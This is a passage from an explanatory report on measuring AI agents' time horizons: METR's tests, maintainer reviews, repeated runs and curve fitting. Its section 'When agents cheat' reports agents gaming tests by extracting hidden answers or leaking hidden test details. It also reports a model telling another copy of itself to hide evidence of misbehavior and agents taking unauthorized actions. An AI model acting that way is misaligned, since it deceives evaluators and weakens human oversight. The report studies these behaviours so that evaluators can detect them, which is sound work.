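The people who would use the work can judge things that neither the tests nor a rubric covers. METR (2025) compared tests with this kind of review on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers, the developers who look after a project and decide which changes to accept, had already resolved each issue in 20 minutes to four hours and written tests for their solutions. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the same issues without seeing the tests, and its solutions passed them in 38% of runs, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

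METR's researchers then read 15 of the agent's submissions and checked each for five faults: core functions that didn't work, too few tests, missing documentation, formatting errors, and other problems with code quality. They counted a submission as ready to merge into the project only if it had none of these faults, and none of the 15 qualified. Four had passed the maintainers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its core functions that the maintainers' tests had missed.

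The four submissions had some value. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each one ready, about a third of the 1.3 hours the maintainers had spent on each issue on average. These are rough estimates by researchers who didn't work on the projects. Both projects also have unusually strict standards, and METR used a simple scaffold.

The agent passed the tests on 38% of the issues, which averaged 1.3 hours. That is roughly what its time horizon would suggest, since METR had put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about an hour. The horizon therefore predicted fairly well how often the agent would pass tests on real software, but it was a poor guide to how often a maintainer could use the agent's work without changes.

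In a larger study by METR (2026), four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 changes that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark related to SWE-Bench Pro. The changes addressed 95 issues and came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of the changes and failed 31. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each change. They decided whether to accept it much as they would in their normal work, except that they ignored missing tests and couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks.

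METR mixed in 47 changes by human developers that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so a rejection doesn't prove that a change is bad. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would get a corrected score of 50%.

After the correction, acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below test pass rates, compared with 35 points before it. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests. The correction assumes that maintainers reject good work by agents as often as good work by people. METR acknowledges that maintainers may have recognized some of the old human changes. In that case, the 68% acceptance rate for those changes is too high, and the agents' corrected scores are too low.

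Maintainers rejected some changes over style or a project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to measure. They rejected others for breaking unrelated code or not fixing the reported problem, which suggests the tests were too lax. When they reviewed changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, they found only one issue on which the tests had been too strict and rejected a valid solution.

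Neither study shows that agents can't produce acceptable work. The agents had one attempt and no feedback from a reviewer, whereas human developers usually revise their changes after feedback. METR expects that better prompting would solve many of the problems. It also found weak evidence that acceptance rates were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. But that difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that were the best at their release. The results support adjusting test scores downward for models from 2024 and 2025, but they don't support a claim that the gap is widening.

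### When agents cheat

METR excluded several runs from its 2025 study because the agent had found the maintainers' own solution on GitHub. Excluding them had little effect on that study, but a similar choice decided the result when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its time-horizon suite in June.

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a strategy the task forbids, instead of solving the task. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold.

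An evaluator can count cheating runs as failures, leave them out, or count them as successes. The table applies each rule to ten invented runs (two honest successes, three honest failures and five cheating runs), then gives METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Cheating runs count as | Success rate in the example | GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 2 of 10, or 20% | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
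| Nothing (left out) | 2 of 5, or 40% | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | 7 of 10, or 70% | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure. An agent that cheats hasn't done the task, and a customer who wanted working software wouldn't have received any. But an agent that takes a shortcut might have been able to do the work honestly, so the rule can make it look less capable than it is.

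Leaving out the cheating runs avoids guessing what the agent would have done without the shortcut, but it works well only if agents cheat equally often on every task, and they probably don't. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or unauthorized actions to complete them or appear to complete them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, dropping the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

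One argument for counting the runs as successes is that the agent reached the result the evaluator chose to measure. Exploiting a bug can also take considerable skill. Whether a method counts as forbidden or merely clever depends on how the evaluator words the task, and METR believes that wording and prompts affect how often models cheat. But a horizon of 270 hours would mean that the agent had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person almost seven working weeks. Finding a hidden answer isn't evidence that it can do so, and METR's suite isn't reliable above 16 hours.

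METR endorsed none of the three figures because the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. The lowest figure would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out, and the highest would put it far beyond any model METR had measured. METR assessed the risk using other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of other leading models in software and research. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published report, although METR says their review didn't change its conclusions.

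All three figures also depend on finding the cheating. METR uses AI models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and its staff flag others by hand. Several reviewers then examine the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores. Any cheating that isn't flagged still counts as success. The problem extends beyond one model. In METR's review of leading agents in February and March 2026, at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate, according to Metavert.

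Records of the agent's reasoning make it easier to screen for cheating. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes a finding that the model explicitly justified the exploit in its written reasoning in 72% of cheating episodes. The true share is probably lower, because the figure covers only detected episodes, and cheating is harder to detect when the model doesn't mention it. Terminal-Bench requires a full record of every passing run on its public leaderboard and scores a run 0 if the agent exploited a loophole, most often by finding a solution online.

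A low rate of detected cheating is not always reassuring. OpenAI told METR of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, because this openness suggested that monitoring would also catch more serious problems. METR says it could become more concerned if a later model appeared to misbehave much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

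## Running the agents and counting successes

Before reviewing runs for cheating, the evaluator has to choose a scaffold, set limits on each run, and decide how many times the agent will attempt each task. These decisions affect the success rate and how much a reader can conclude from it.

### Setting up the runs

METR begins with a small set of practice tasks that don't count toward the result. Its staff use them to learn how a new model behaves, choose a scaffold, and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They keep these tasks separate because a scaffold tuned on the test tasks could raise the score there without making the agent better at anything else. METR then runs the agent six times on every task in the full suite, roughly a thousand runs in all. In theory this takes about a day, but it usually takes one or two weeks because software breaks, tasks need fixing, and people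 have to review suspicious runs.

METR mostly uses two scaffolds. In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and chooses its next action. In Triframe, the model proposes several actions at each step and rates them, and the scaffold carries out the highest-rated one. AI companies offer more polished scaffolds for programmers, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, so METR's scaffolds might understate what agents can do. METR (2026) tested this by running Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. Neither model had a significantly longer time horizon than in METR's scaffolds. In simulated repeats of the comparison, Claude Code beat ReAct 50.7% of the time, and Codex beat Triframe 14.5% of the time.

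One likely reason is that the companies build these products for a user who checks in along the way. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although no user was present. The comparison covers only two models, and a poorly matched scaffold can still lower measured performance. In an earlier preliminary test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a horizon of under an hour in Codex, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own scaffold.

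Each run also has a limit on tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. If the limit is too low, an agent that was making progress counts as a failure. METR checks for this by recalculating the horizon at lower limits, counting any run still unfinished at each limit as a failure. If the horizon stops rising well before the real limit, more tokens would probably not help. For Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, the horizon hadn't clearly leveled off by the limit of 8 million tokens, so METR repeated the test with 32 million, and the result barely changed. Other benchmarks have much tighter limits. In Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, most failed runs ran out of time, so the success rate partly measures speed.

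### Failures caused by the set-up

Some runs fail because of the computer they run on. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six settings for memory and processing power. Under the strictest limits, 5.8% of tasks ended in computing environment errors, compared with 0.5% when there were no limits. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher without limits than under the strictest ones.

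The crashes explain less of that difference than they seem to. Raising the allowance to three times the recommended level cut the crash rate from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate hardly changed, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Above three times, the extra memory let agents use methods that would otherwise have been impossible. On one statistics task, some models began by installing a large collection of software packages, which used up the memory before they had written any of the solution. Others wrote the mathematics themselves and needed far less. Strict limits therefore favor agents that use little memory, while generous limits also let agents that rely on heavy tools succeed. Anthropic advises skepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups.

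METR's staff read failed runs to find faults of this kind. In the scaffold comparison, they found that the scoring program had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks, and they re-scored those runs. METR found seven faulty tasks when testing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and removing them raised the model's horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR calls this procedure highly biased, because reading only failed runs misses any faults that helped the agent. Removing the same tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by a similar proportion, about 28%, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed.

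### Two meanings of 50%

An agent that succeeds in half of its runs might have an even chance on every task, or it might always succeed on half of the tasks and never on the others. Running each task several times shows which is closer to the truth. If the agent has an even chance on every task and the runs are independent, it will succeed at least once in five tries on about 97% of tasks (1 − 0.5⁵) and all five times on about 3% (0.5⁵). If it always succeeds on half of the tasks and never on the others, both figures are 50%.

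GPT-5 was in between. The tasks near its horizon split about evenly into tasks it always completed, tasks it always failed, and tasks with mixed results. The last row of the table shows what five tries would give if GPT-5 had an even chance of completing each mixed task.

| Agent's chances | One try | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance on every task | 50% | 97% | 3% |
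| Always succeeds on half, never on half | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A third always, a third never, a third even | 50% | 66% | 34% |

Papers call the chance of at least one success in k tries pass@k, or best-of-k, and the chance of k successes in k tries pass^k, or all-of-k. An evaluator who has run a task m times and seen c successes can estimate both by considering every way of picking k of those runs:

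best-of-k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

all-of-k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. If an agent succeeds in 4 of 10 runs on a task, there are 252 possible sets of five runs, and 6 of those sets contain no success. Its best-of-five figure is 1 − 6/252, or 97.6%, and its all-of-five figure is zero. The evaluator then averages each figure over all the tasks.

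In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) applied these formulas to 60,000 runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They tested three models in two scaffolds with two settings for randomness, and ran every task ten times in each combination. One agent, built on the model DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks on a single try, 52.9% at least once in five tries, and 15.5% in all five. With the same 34.4% chance on every task, it would have solved 88% at least once and less than 1% all five times, so retrying helped far less than the single-try rate alone would suggest.

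Which figure matters depends on whether the user can tell a good attempt from a bad one. A programmer with reliable tests can run an agent five times and keep a version that passes. A person who can't check the work can't pick out a successful attempt, so the relevant figure is the all-of-five rate, which shows how much of the work the agent does dependably.

Choosing the best result afterwards can also make agents look much stronger than they are. METR calculated a horizon for an imaginary agent that matched the best real agent on each task. It was about 10 hours, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of less than three. METR used this figure to show that its suite could still measure longer horizons than any agent had reached. It didn't think anyone could build a system that came close to 10 hours with one attempt per task.

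### Why more tasks help more than more runs

A success rate based on one run per task depends a good deal on luck. When Bjarnason and colleagues repeated the same test ten times, the highest and lowest success rates were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart, depending on the agent. An improvement of two or three points between single runs may therefore not be real. The variation remained even when the model was set to always choose its most probable next word, because tiny numerical differences in the computation can still change which word that is. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and went on to try different solutions.

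Luck matters more in suites of long tasks because these suites have fewer tasks. In several of these tests, the standard deviation between repeats was about 1.5 points over 500 tasks. Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench has 46 tasks, so if its runs were equally unpredictable, the standard deviation would be about 5 points.

An agent can get very different scores on the same task from one run to the next. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. But a third model, Doubao, scored 0.10 all three times, so further runs would probably have added little.

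Doubao's pattern is the more common one in METR's data. Nguyen and Fithian found that when an agent ran the same task repeatedly, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. Some of this agreement is inevitable because many tasks are far too easy or too hard for a given agent. But if the chance of success depended only on a task's length and every run were independent, the runs would all agree in about 60% of cases. The first run therefore largely predicts the others, so repeated runs provide less information than the same number of runs on new tasks.

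The effect on error bars is easy to calculate. Suppose an evaluator draws n tasks at random from a large collection and runs each one m times. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured success rate and the true rate for the whole collection, is

√(V/n + W/(n·m)),

where V is the variance of the agent's chances from task to task and W is the average of p(1 − p), the randomness left within each task. More runs reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both. The table compares ways of doing the test, for the three kinds of agent above.

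| Agent's chances | 20 tasks, 1 run each | 20 tasks, 6 runs each | 120 tasks, 1 run each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance on every task | 11 points | 5 points | 5 points |
| A third always, a third never, a third even | 11 points | 10 points | 5 points |
| Always succeeds on half, never on half | 11 points | 11 points | 5 points |

For an agent like GPT-5, running each of 20 tasks six times instead of once barely reduces the error in the measured success rate, but spreading the same 120 runs over 120 tasks cuts it by more than half. Evaluators still repeat tasks, partly because another run needs only computing, while another long task has to be written, tested and timed. A few repeats are also the only way to distinguish an agent that is unreliable on every task from one that is reliable on half of them.

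The calculation assumes that the tasks are unrelated, but many of METR's are similar to each other. Its 228 tasks belong to 79 families, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, and an agent that can do one puzzle can probably do another. METR therefore gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n, so that a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. Adding another crossword puzzle would improve the measurement less than adding a new kind of task.

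Kwa and colleagues calculate error bars with a method called the hierarchical bootstrap. A computer draws 79 families at random from the 79 in the suite, allowing repeats, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It draws tasks within each chosen family in the same way, then runs within each task. It calculates the agent's horizon from this resampled dataset and repeats the procedure thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Drawing only runs would give a much narrower interval, but it would show only how the result might change if METR tested the same 228 tasks again. Drawing families and tasks as well accounts for how the result might have differed if METR had written other tasks.

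The resulting intervals are wide. METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* explains why a suite of 228 tasks can give such imprecise estimates. The tasks that an agent completes about half the time largely determine its horizon, and few tasks in the suite are long enough to be that hard for strong models. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 98% of runs on the 82 tasks that take people less than four minutes, and those runs are almost no help in estimating the task length at which its success falls to 50%. The January 2026 expansion of the suite raised the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, and METR reports that this narrowed the intervals for recent models considerably.

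Even after the expansion, a handful of tasks could move a result by hours. METR (2026) recalculated horizons without the 15% of tasks that are public. For most models the horizon changed by 5% to 10%, but for Opus 4.6 it fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, on which Opus 4.6 had done unusually well. METR found no sign that the model had memorized the answers. METR also concluded that the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty in a horizon, often a factor of two in each direction.

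Much of this uncertainty is common to all the models. If METR's eight-hour tasks happen to be easy, every strong model's horizon will be too long, which is why Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend than in any single horizon. Two models' intervals can also overlap widely even when one model is clearly better. Resampling the same tasks for both models and calculating the difference between their horizons each time gives a fairer comparison.

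### Longer runs and fresh starts

A time budget can be spent on one long run or several shorter ones, and its size can determine whether people or agents score higher. For RE-Bench, Wijk and colleagues (2024) gave agents and human experts the same research problems and the same amount of time. The best agents scored higher than the experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored higher when both had eight. The agents made quick progress and then gained less from additional hours. The number of runs that gave the best score within a fixed time budget also varied by agent.

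That result is now out of date. Kwa and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched the experts' average eight-hour score in 4% of runs, and that o3, released two months later, did so in 40%. METR reports that by early 2026, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of runs on each of the four RE-Bench tasks that Opus 4.5 had not fully mastered.

How to divide an agent's time is still an open question. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied it using recorded runs from AutoLab and FrontierSWE, two benchmarks that score an agent's work repeatedly during a run and keep the best result. From these scores, they could calculate what would have happened if the harness had stopped a run early and switched to another recorded run of the same model on the same task.

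Agents often stopped long before their time ran out. On AutoLab, where tasks have budgets of 2 to 12 hours, 66% of runs ended because the agent decided to stop, typically after about a third of its time. Using the leftover time for fresh runs, and keeping the best result, added 4.4 points out of 100 on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE.

Adding a rule to restart agents that were still working but had gone a fifth of the budget without improving lowered scores by 4.6 points on AutoLab and 11.5 on FrontierSWE. A restart discards the run's work, and a stalled run may still have a lot to gain. For example, two runs by the same model on the same task had each gone about a tenth of the budget without improving. The run at 65 points later gained 22.7, while the one at 91 gained 1.0.

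These are calculations from old runs, and they assume an agent would behave the same way if told it had less time. They also need a grader that can score unfinished work, which many real jobs lack. Returning the last attempt instead of the best one turned the benefit of restarting into a loss of about 8 points. Zheng and colleagues cite other research from 2026 with mixed results. Liu and colleagues found that the gains from continuing a long session eventually fall below those from independent attempts, and Hu and colleagues found that the better choice depends on the model.

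How an evaluator counts unused time can reverse a ranking. The table shows four of the seven models in the AutoLab data, ranked by points gained relative to the time they were allowed and relative to the time they worked.

| Model | Typical share of budget used | Rank by time allowed | Rank by time worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 95% | 1 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64% | 4 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21% | 6 | 1 |
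| GPT-5.5 | 21% | 7 | 2 |

The last column could favor models that stop early, since the first improvements are usually the easiest. The researchers also compared all seven models over the same early stretch, from 5% to 20% of the budget, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 still ranked first and third. Both worked quickly but stopped early. A customer who pays by the hour might prefer them, while one who wants the best result by a deadline would do better with DeepSeek V4 Pro, or with a harness that restarts the other two when they stop.

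## Turning success rates into a time horizon

For each task an agent attempted, an evaluator knows how long the task takes a human and what share of the agent's runs succeeded. METR fits a curve relating the two and reads the time horizon off it. The result depends on the type of curve chosen as well as the data, especially for the strongest models and for high success rates.

### Fitting the curve

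A success rate can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so a straight line through the rates would eventually give impossible values. METR uses logistic regression, which fits a straight line to the log-odds instead. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. An even chance has log-odds of 0. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so its log-odds are ln 4, or about 1.39.

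For each agent, the method assumes that

log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(human time).

The base-2 logarithm counts doublings, so every doubling of a task's human time lowers the log-odds by b. A larger b means a steeper fall in success as tasks get longer. The calculation has three steps:

1. Score every run as a success or a failure, and take log₂ of each task's human time in minutes.
2. Have a computer find the values of a and b that make the agent's observed results most probable, giving less weight to tasks that resemble each other.
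3. Find the human time at which the curve crosses the chosen success rate. At 50% the log-odds are zero, so log₂(horizon) = a/b. At any other rate p, log₂(horizon) = (a − ln(p/(1 − p)))/b.

Suppose an agent has b = 0.6 and a 50% horizon of four hours, or 240 minutes. Then a = 0.6 × log₂(240) = 4.74, and the curve gives these predictions:

| Human time | Doublings from four hours | Log-odds | Predicted success rate |
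|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | −4 | 2.4 | 92% |
| 1 hour | −2 | 1.2 | 77% |
| 4 hours | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 16 hours | +2 | −1.2 | 23% |
| 64 hours | +4 | −2.4 | 8% |

An agent with a four-hour horizon therefore fails almost a quarter of one-hour tasks, and it completes almost a quarter of 16-hour tasks.

An 80% success rate corresponds to log-odds of ln 4, or 1.39. Each halving of the human time adds 0.6 to the log-odds, so getting there from the 50% horizon of 240 minutes takes 1.39/0.6 = 2.31 halvings, which gives an 80% horizon of about 48 minutes. A 99% success rate corresponds to log-odds of ln 99, or 4.60, which takes 7.66 halvings and gives a horizon of about 70 seconds.

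### Why the 99% figure is unreliable

The 48-minute figure is a reasonable estimate, but the 70-second figure is little more than a product of the formula and depends heavily on the slope, b. If b were 0.5 instead of 0.6, the 80% horizon would fall from 48 to 35 minutes, while the 99% horizon would fall from 70 to 25 seconds. If b were 0.7, the 99% horizon would be two and a half minutes.

Measuring the 99% horizon directly would take far more tasks than METR has. An evaluator would need about 1,600 unrelated tasks of roughly the same length to measure a 99% success rate to within half a percentage point, and METR's whole suite has 228. METR adds that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time, and that broken tasks would matter more. For example, if the scoring program rejected correct answers on 1% of the tasks, a perfect agent would score only 99%.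 Kwa and colleagues don't report horizons at very high success rates, and say their dataset is too small to measure even a 95% horizon with confidence.

Many jobs require an unsupervised agent to succeed at least 99% of the time, and a published 50% horizon gives almost no information about which tasks an agent can do that reliably.

### The first trend

The method comes from Kwa and colleagues' 2025 paper, which borrowed it from psychological testing. Item-response theory, the statistics behind many standardized exams, places people and questions on a single scale, so that a person has an even chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals their ability. Exam designers usually estimate a question's difficulty from people's answers, but Kwa and colleagues based a task's difficulty on how long people take to complete it.

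They tested 12 leading models released between 2019 and 2025 on their 170 tasks, with about eight runs per task, and fitted a separate curve for each model. Horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date. Its slope gave a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The curves used to calculate each model's horizon don't use release dates, so they don't force the trend to be exponential.

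The very short tasks could have distorted the trend, since they supply nearly all the information about the earliest models. When the researchers left out those tasks and used only models from 2023 onward, the trend agreed with the one since 2019, though it was about 20% faster. o3 was also further above the long-run line than chance would easily explain, which suggested that progress had sped up.

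The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. A roughly constant slope would produce this pattern, because if b stays the same while a rises, the whole curve moves toward longer tasks and the ratio between the two horizons doesn't change.

### A constant chance of failure

The logistic curve describes how success falls with human time without explaining why. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve with an explanation attached. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, suggested that an agent is equally likely to fail during each minute of work, counting the minutes a person would need. Success then falls like the number of atoms left in a radioactive sample:

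chance of success = 0.5^(t/h),

where t is the task's human time and h is the agent's 50% horizon, which acts as its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with an even chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, which explains why an agent that can do one-day tasks can't simply do two-day tasks by working for longer.

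An agent would have a constant failure rate if a task were a chain of subtasks that all had to succeed and the agent rarely recovered from a failed one. This curve has one adjustable number per agent, while the logistic curve has two, so only this curve fixes the ratios between an agent's horizons. Every agent's 80% horizon should be ln 0.8/ln 0.5 = 0.322 times its 50% horizon, or about a third, and its 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of its 50% horizon.

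Ord compared the prediction with METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Forum user tdko lists METR's original figures for o3 and GPT-5. METR's March 2026 analysis implies an 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | 80% horizon predicted by a constant failure rate | Slope b implied by the two horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 | 19 min | 0.70 |
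| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 | 30 min | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 | 44 min | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 | 3 h 52 min | 0.41 |

The prediction is too high for all four models, and the gap widens from one to the next. Ord treated the gap for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as within the margin of error, which was reasonable. The models were tested on many of the same tasks, so the four results aren't independent. A fault in METR's fitting procedure also made the 80% horizons in the first three rows somewhat too low. But the largest gap is in the last row, which uses a figure from after METR corrected the fault in March 2026.

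In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts the results of a more general curve, the Weibull:

chance of success = 0.5^((t/h)^k).

With k = 1, this is the constant-rate curve. With k below 1, an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets. Estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly near 0.6, and changed little as models improved, so progress had come from a lower failure rate throughout the task. With k = 0.6, the 80% horizon is 15% of the 50% horizon, which is closer to the recent measurements than the third that a constant rate gives.

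For people, k was about 0.37, so a person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. One explanation is that people are better at repairing their mistakes. Ord's first paper gives another, which is that the human data combine people of different abilities. Even if each person had a constant failure rate, weaker people would mostly fail on tasks of moderate length, so the successes on long tasks would come mainly from stronger people. This would make the combined failure rate appear to decline.

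The same effect could explain the agents' results, because some tasks are harder per minute than others. Repeated runs of the same task usually all succeed or all fail, so much of the apparent chance of failing per minute comes from the difference between tasks the agent can do and tasks it can't.

All of these curves can fit the middle of the data about equally well but differ for the shortest and longest tasks. The table applies them to an agent with a four-hour horizon.

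| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on 16-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, b = 0.6 | 48 min | 70 seconds | 23% |
| Constant failure rate | 77 min | 3.5 minutes | 6% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 36 min | 12 seconds | 20% |

The gap between the logistic and Weibull curves can be larger than in this example. In one case Ord gives, the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic one. The logistic curve fits METR's data slightly better. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull as the more plausible account of how failure happens, but he concludes that we can't tell from the data which curve is right.

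### METR's correction of March 2026

On March 3, 2026, METR corrected an error in its fitting procedure. The procedure had included regularization, a penalty on large parameter values, which made every curve slightly too flat. According to METR's note, this made horizons too long for strong models, which succeed on most of the suite, because a flatter curve through those successes falls to 50% at a longer task length. It tended to make horizons too short for weak models, which fail on most of the suite.

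Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6's fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12. This change is small compared with the model's confidence interval, which Cotra gives as 5.3 to 66 hours, but that interval covers chance variation in the tasks and runs, not mistakes in the formula. Because the penalty had lengthened the horizons of strong models and tended to shorten those of weak ones, it also made progress look slightly faster than it was.

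Alexander Barry, who wrote the note, then looked for other modeling choices that might matter. One was the logistic curve, which predicts almost certain success on the shortest tasks, even though agents occasionally fail them. The fitting procedure penalizes a failure three times as much when the predicted success rate was 99.9% as when it was 90%, so a few failures on trivial tasks can flatten the whole curve. This lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon.

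Barry demonstrated this by changing the data for Opus 4.6 so that every run on a task shorter than 15 minutes counted as a success. This hypothetical agent is at least as good as the real one on every task. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so few results on very long tasks constrain the far end of the curve.

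Barry also tried about ten alternative methods, including capping the predicted success rate at 99.5%, using curves that allow more failures on easy tasks, and averaging the success rate over tasks of similar length. For Opus 4.6, the highest and lowest 50% horizons differed by a factor of about 1.5, and the 80% horizons by a factor of 2. Most alternatives gave recent models shorter 50% horizons, by up to 35%, and longer 80% horizons, by up to 100%. The results generally stayed within METR's wide confidence intervals, and the estimates changed less for models further from the limit of the suite. Errors in the human times could lower the longest horizons further.

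Barry tested which method predicts best by repeatedly leaving out one family of related tasks, fitting the curve to the rest, and predicting the agent's results on the missing family. The most accurate method was a logistic curve with the same slope for every model. METR's standard method estimates a separate slope for each model, and the extra flexibility seems to add more noise than information.

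With the common slope, Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 35 minutes, or 0.19 times as long. This ratio is close to GPT-5's. So the unusually wide gap between the two horizons of Opus 4.6 may come largely from how METR fitted the curve, and is weak evidence that newer models are less reliable on tasks well within their reach.

### From human time to difficulty

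Barry's comparison kept one assumption in most of the methods: that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (October 2026) dropped it. In their simpler model, the straight line becomes a flexible curve f:

log-odds of success = a − b × f(log₂(human time)).

Each AI model has its own a, but they all share b and f. The function f converts human time to difficulty, and the only restriction on it is that it can't fall as human time rises. The researchers fit its shape to the results of all 26 AI models.

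The second model also gives every task its own difficulty, because one task can be much harder than another of the same length. It also accounts for similarities between tasks in the same family and between repeated runs.

The researchers divided METR's 79 task families into five groups, fitted each model to four of the groups, and predicted results in the fifth. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, combining four measures of accuracy with three ways of weighting the tasks. Both of their models scored better than the common-slope logistic curve on all 12, and the common-slope curve scored better than METR's standard method on 11.

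The fitted f is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which makes a horizon in that stretch hard to interpret. If 4-minute and 15-minute tasks are almost equally difficult, an agent that succeeds on half of the shorter ones will succeed on nearly half of the longer ones, and a slight improvement is enough to move its horizon from 4 minutes to 15. Nguyen and Fithian found that the success rates of two AI models with these horizons differed much less, on tasks of every length, than those of other models whose horizons differed by the same factor.

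Most of the improvement in prediction came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For some of these models, the new horizon was outside METR's 95% confidence interval. For the strongest models, the flexible and straight-line methods gave nearly the same curves. The finding therefore changes estimates of past horizons more than current ones, and claims that progress sped up or slowed down while the best models were in the 2 to 15 minute range warrant caution.

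METR's chart seems to be a good record of growing ability on these tasks, even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading. The second model also estimates each AI model's ability, a, on a scale with no units of time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. METR's straight-line method uses an agent's results on every task, so a flat stretch in one part of the range has little effect on its estimate.

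Nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily with task length beyond 30 hours, where METR's tasks end. The researchers point out that another flat stretch would make horizons rise sharply with little real improvement, while a steep one would make them appear to stall. METR's standard method would not reveal either, because it assumes a straight line.

### Making tasks longer on purpose

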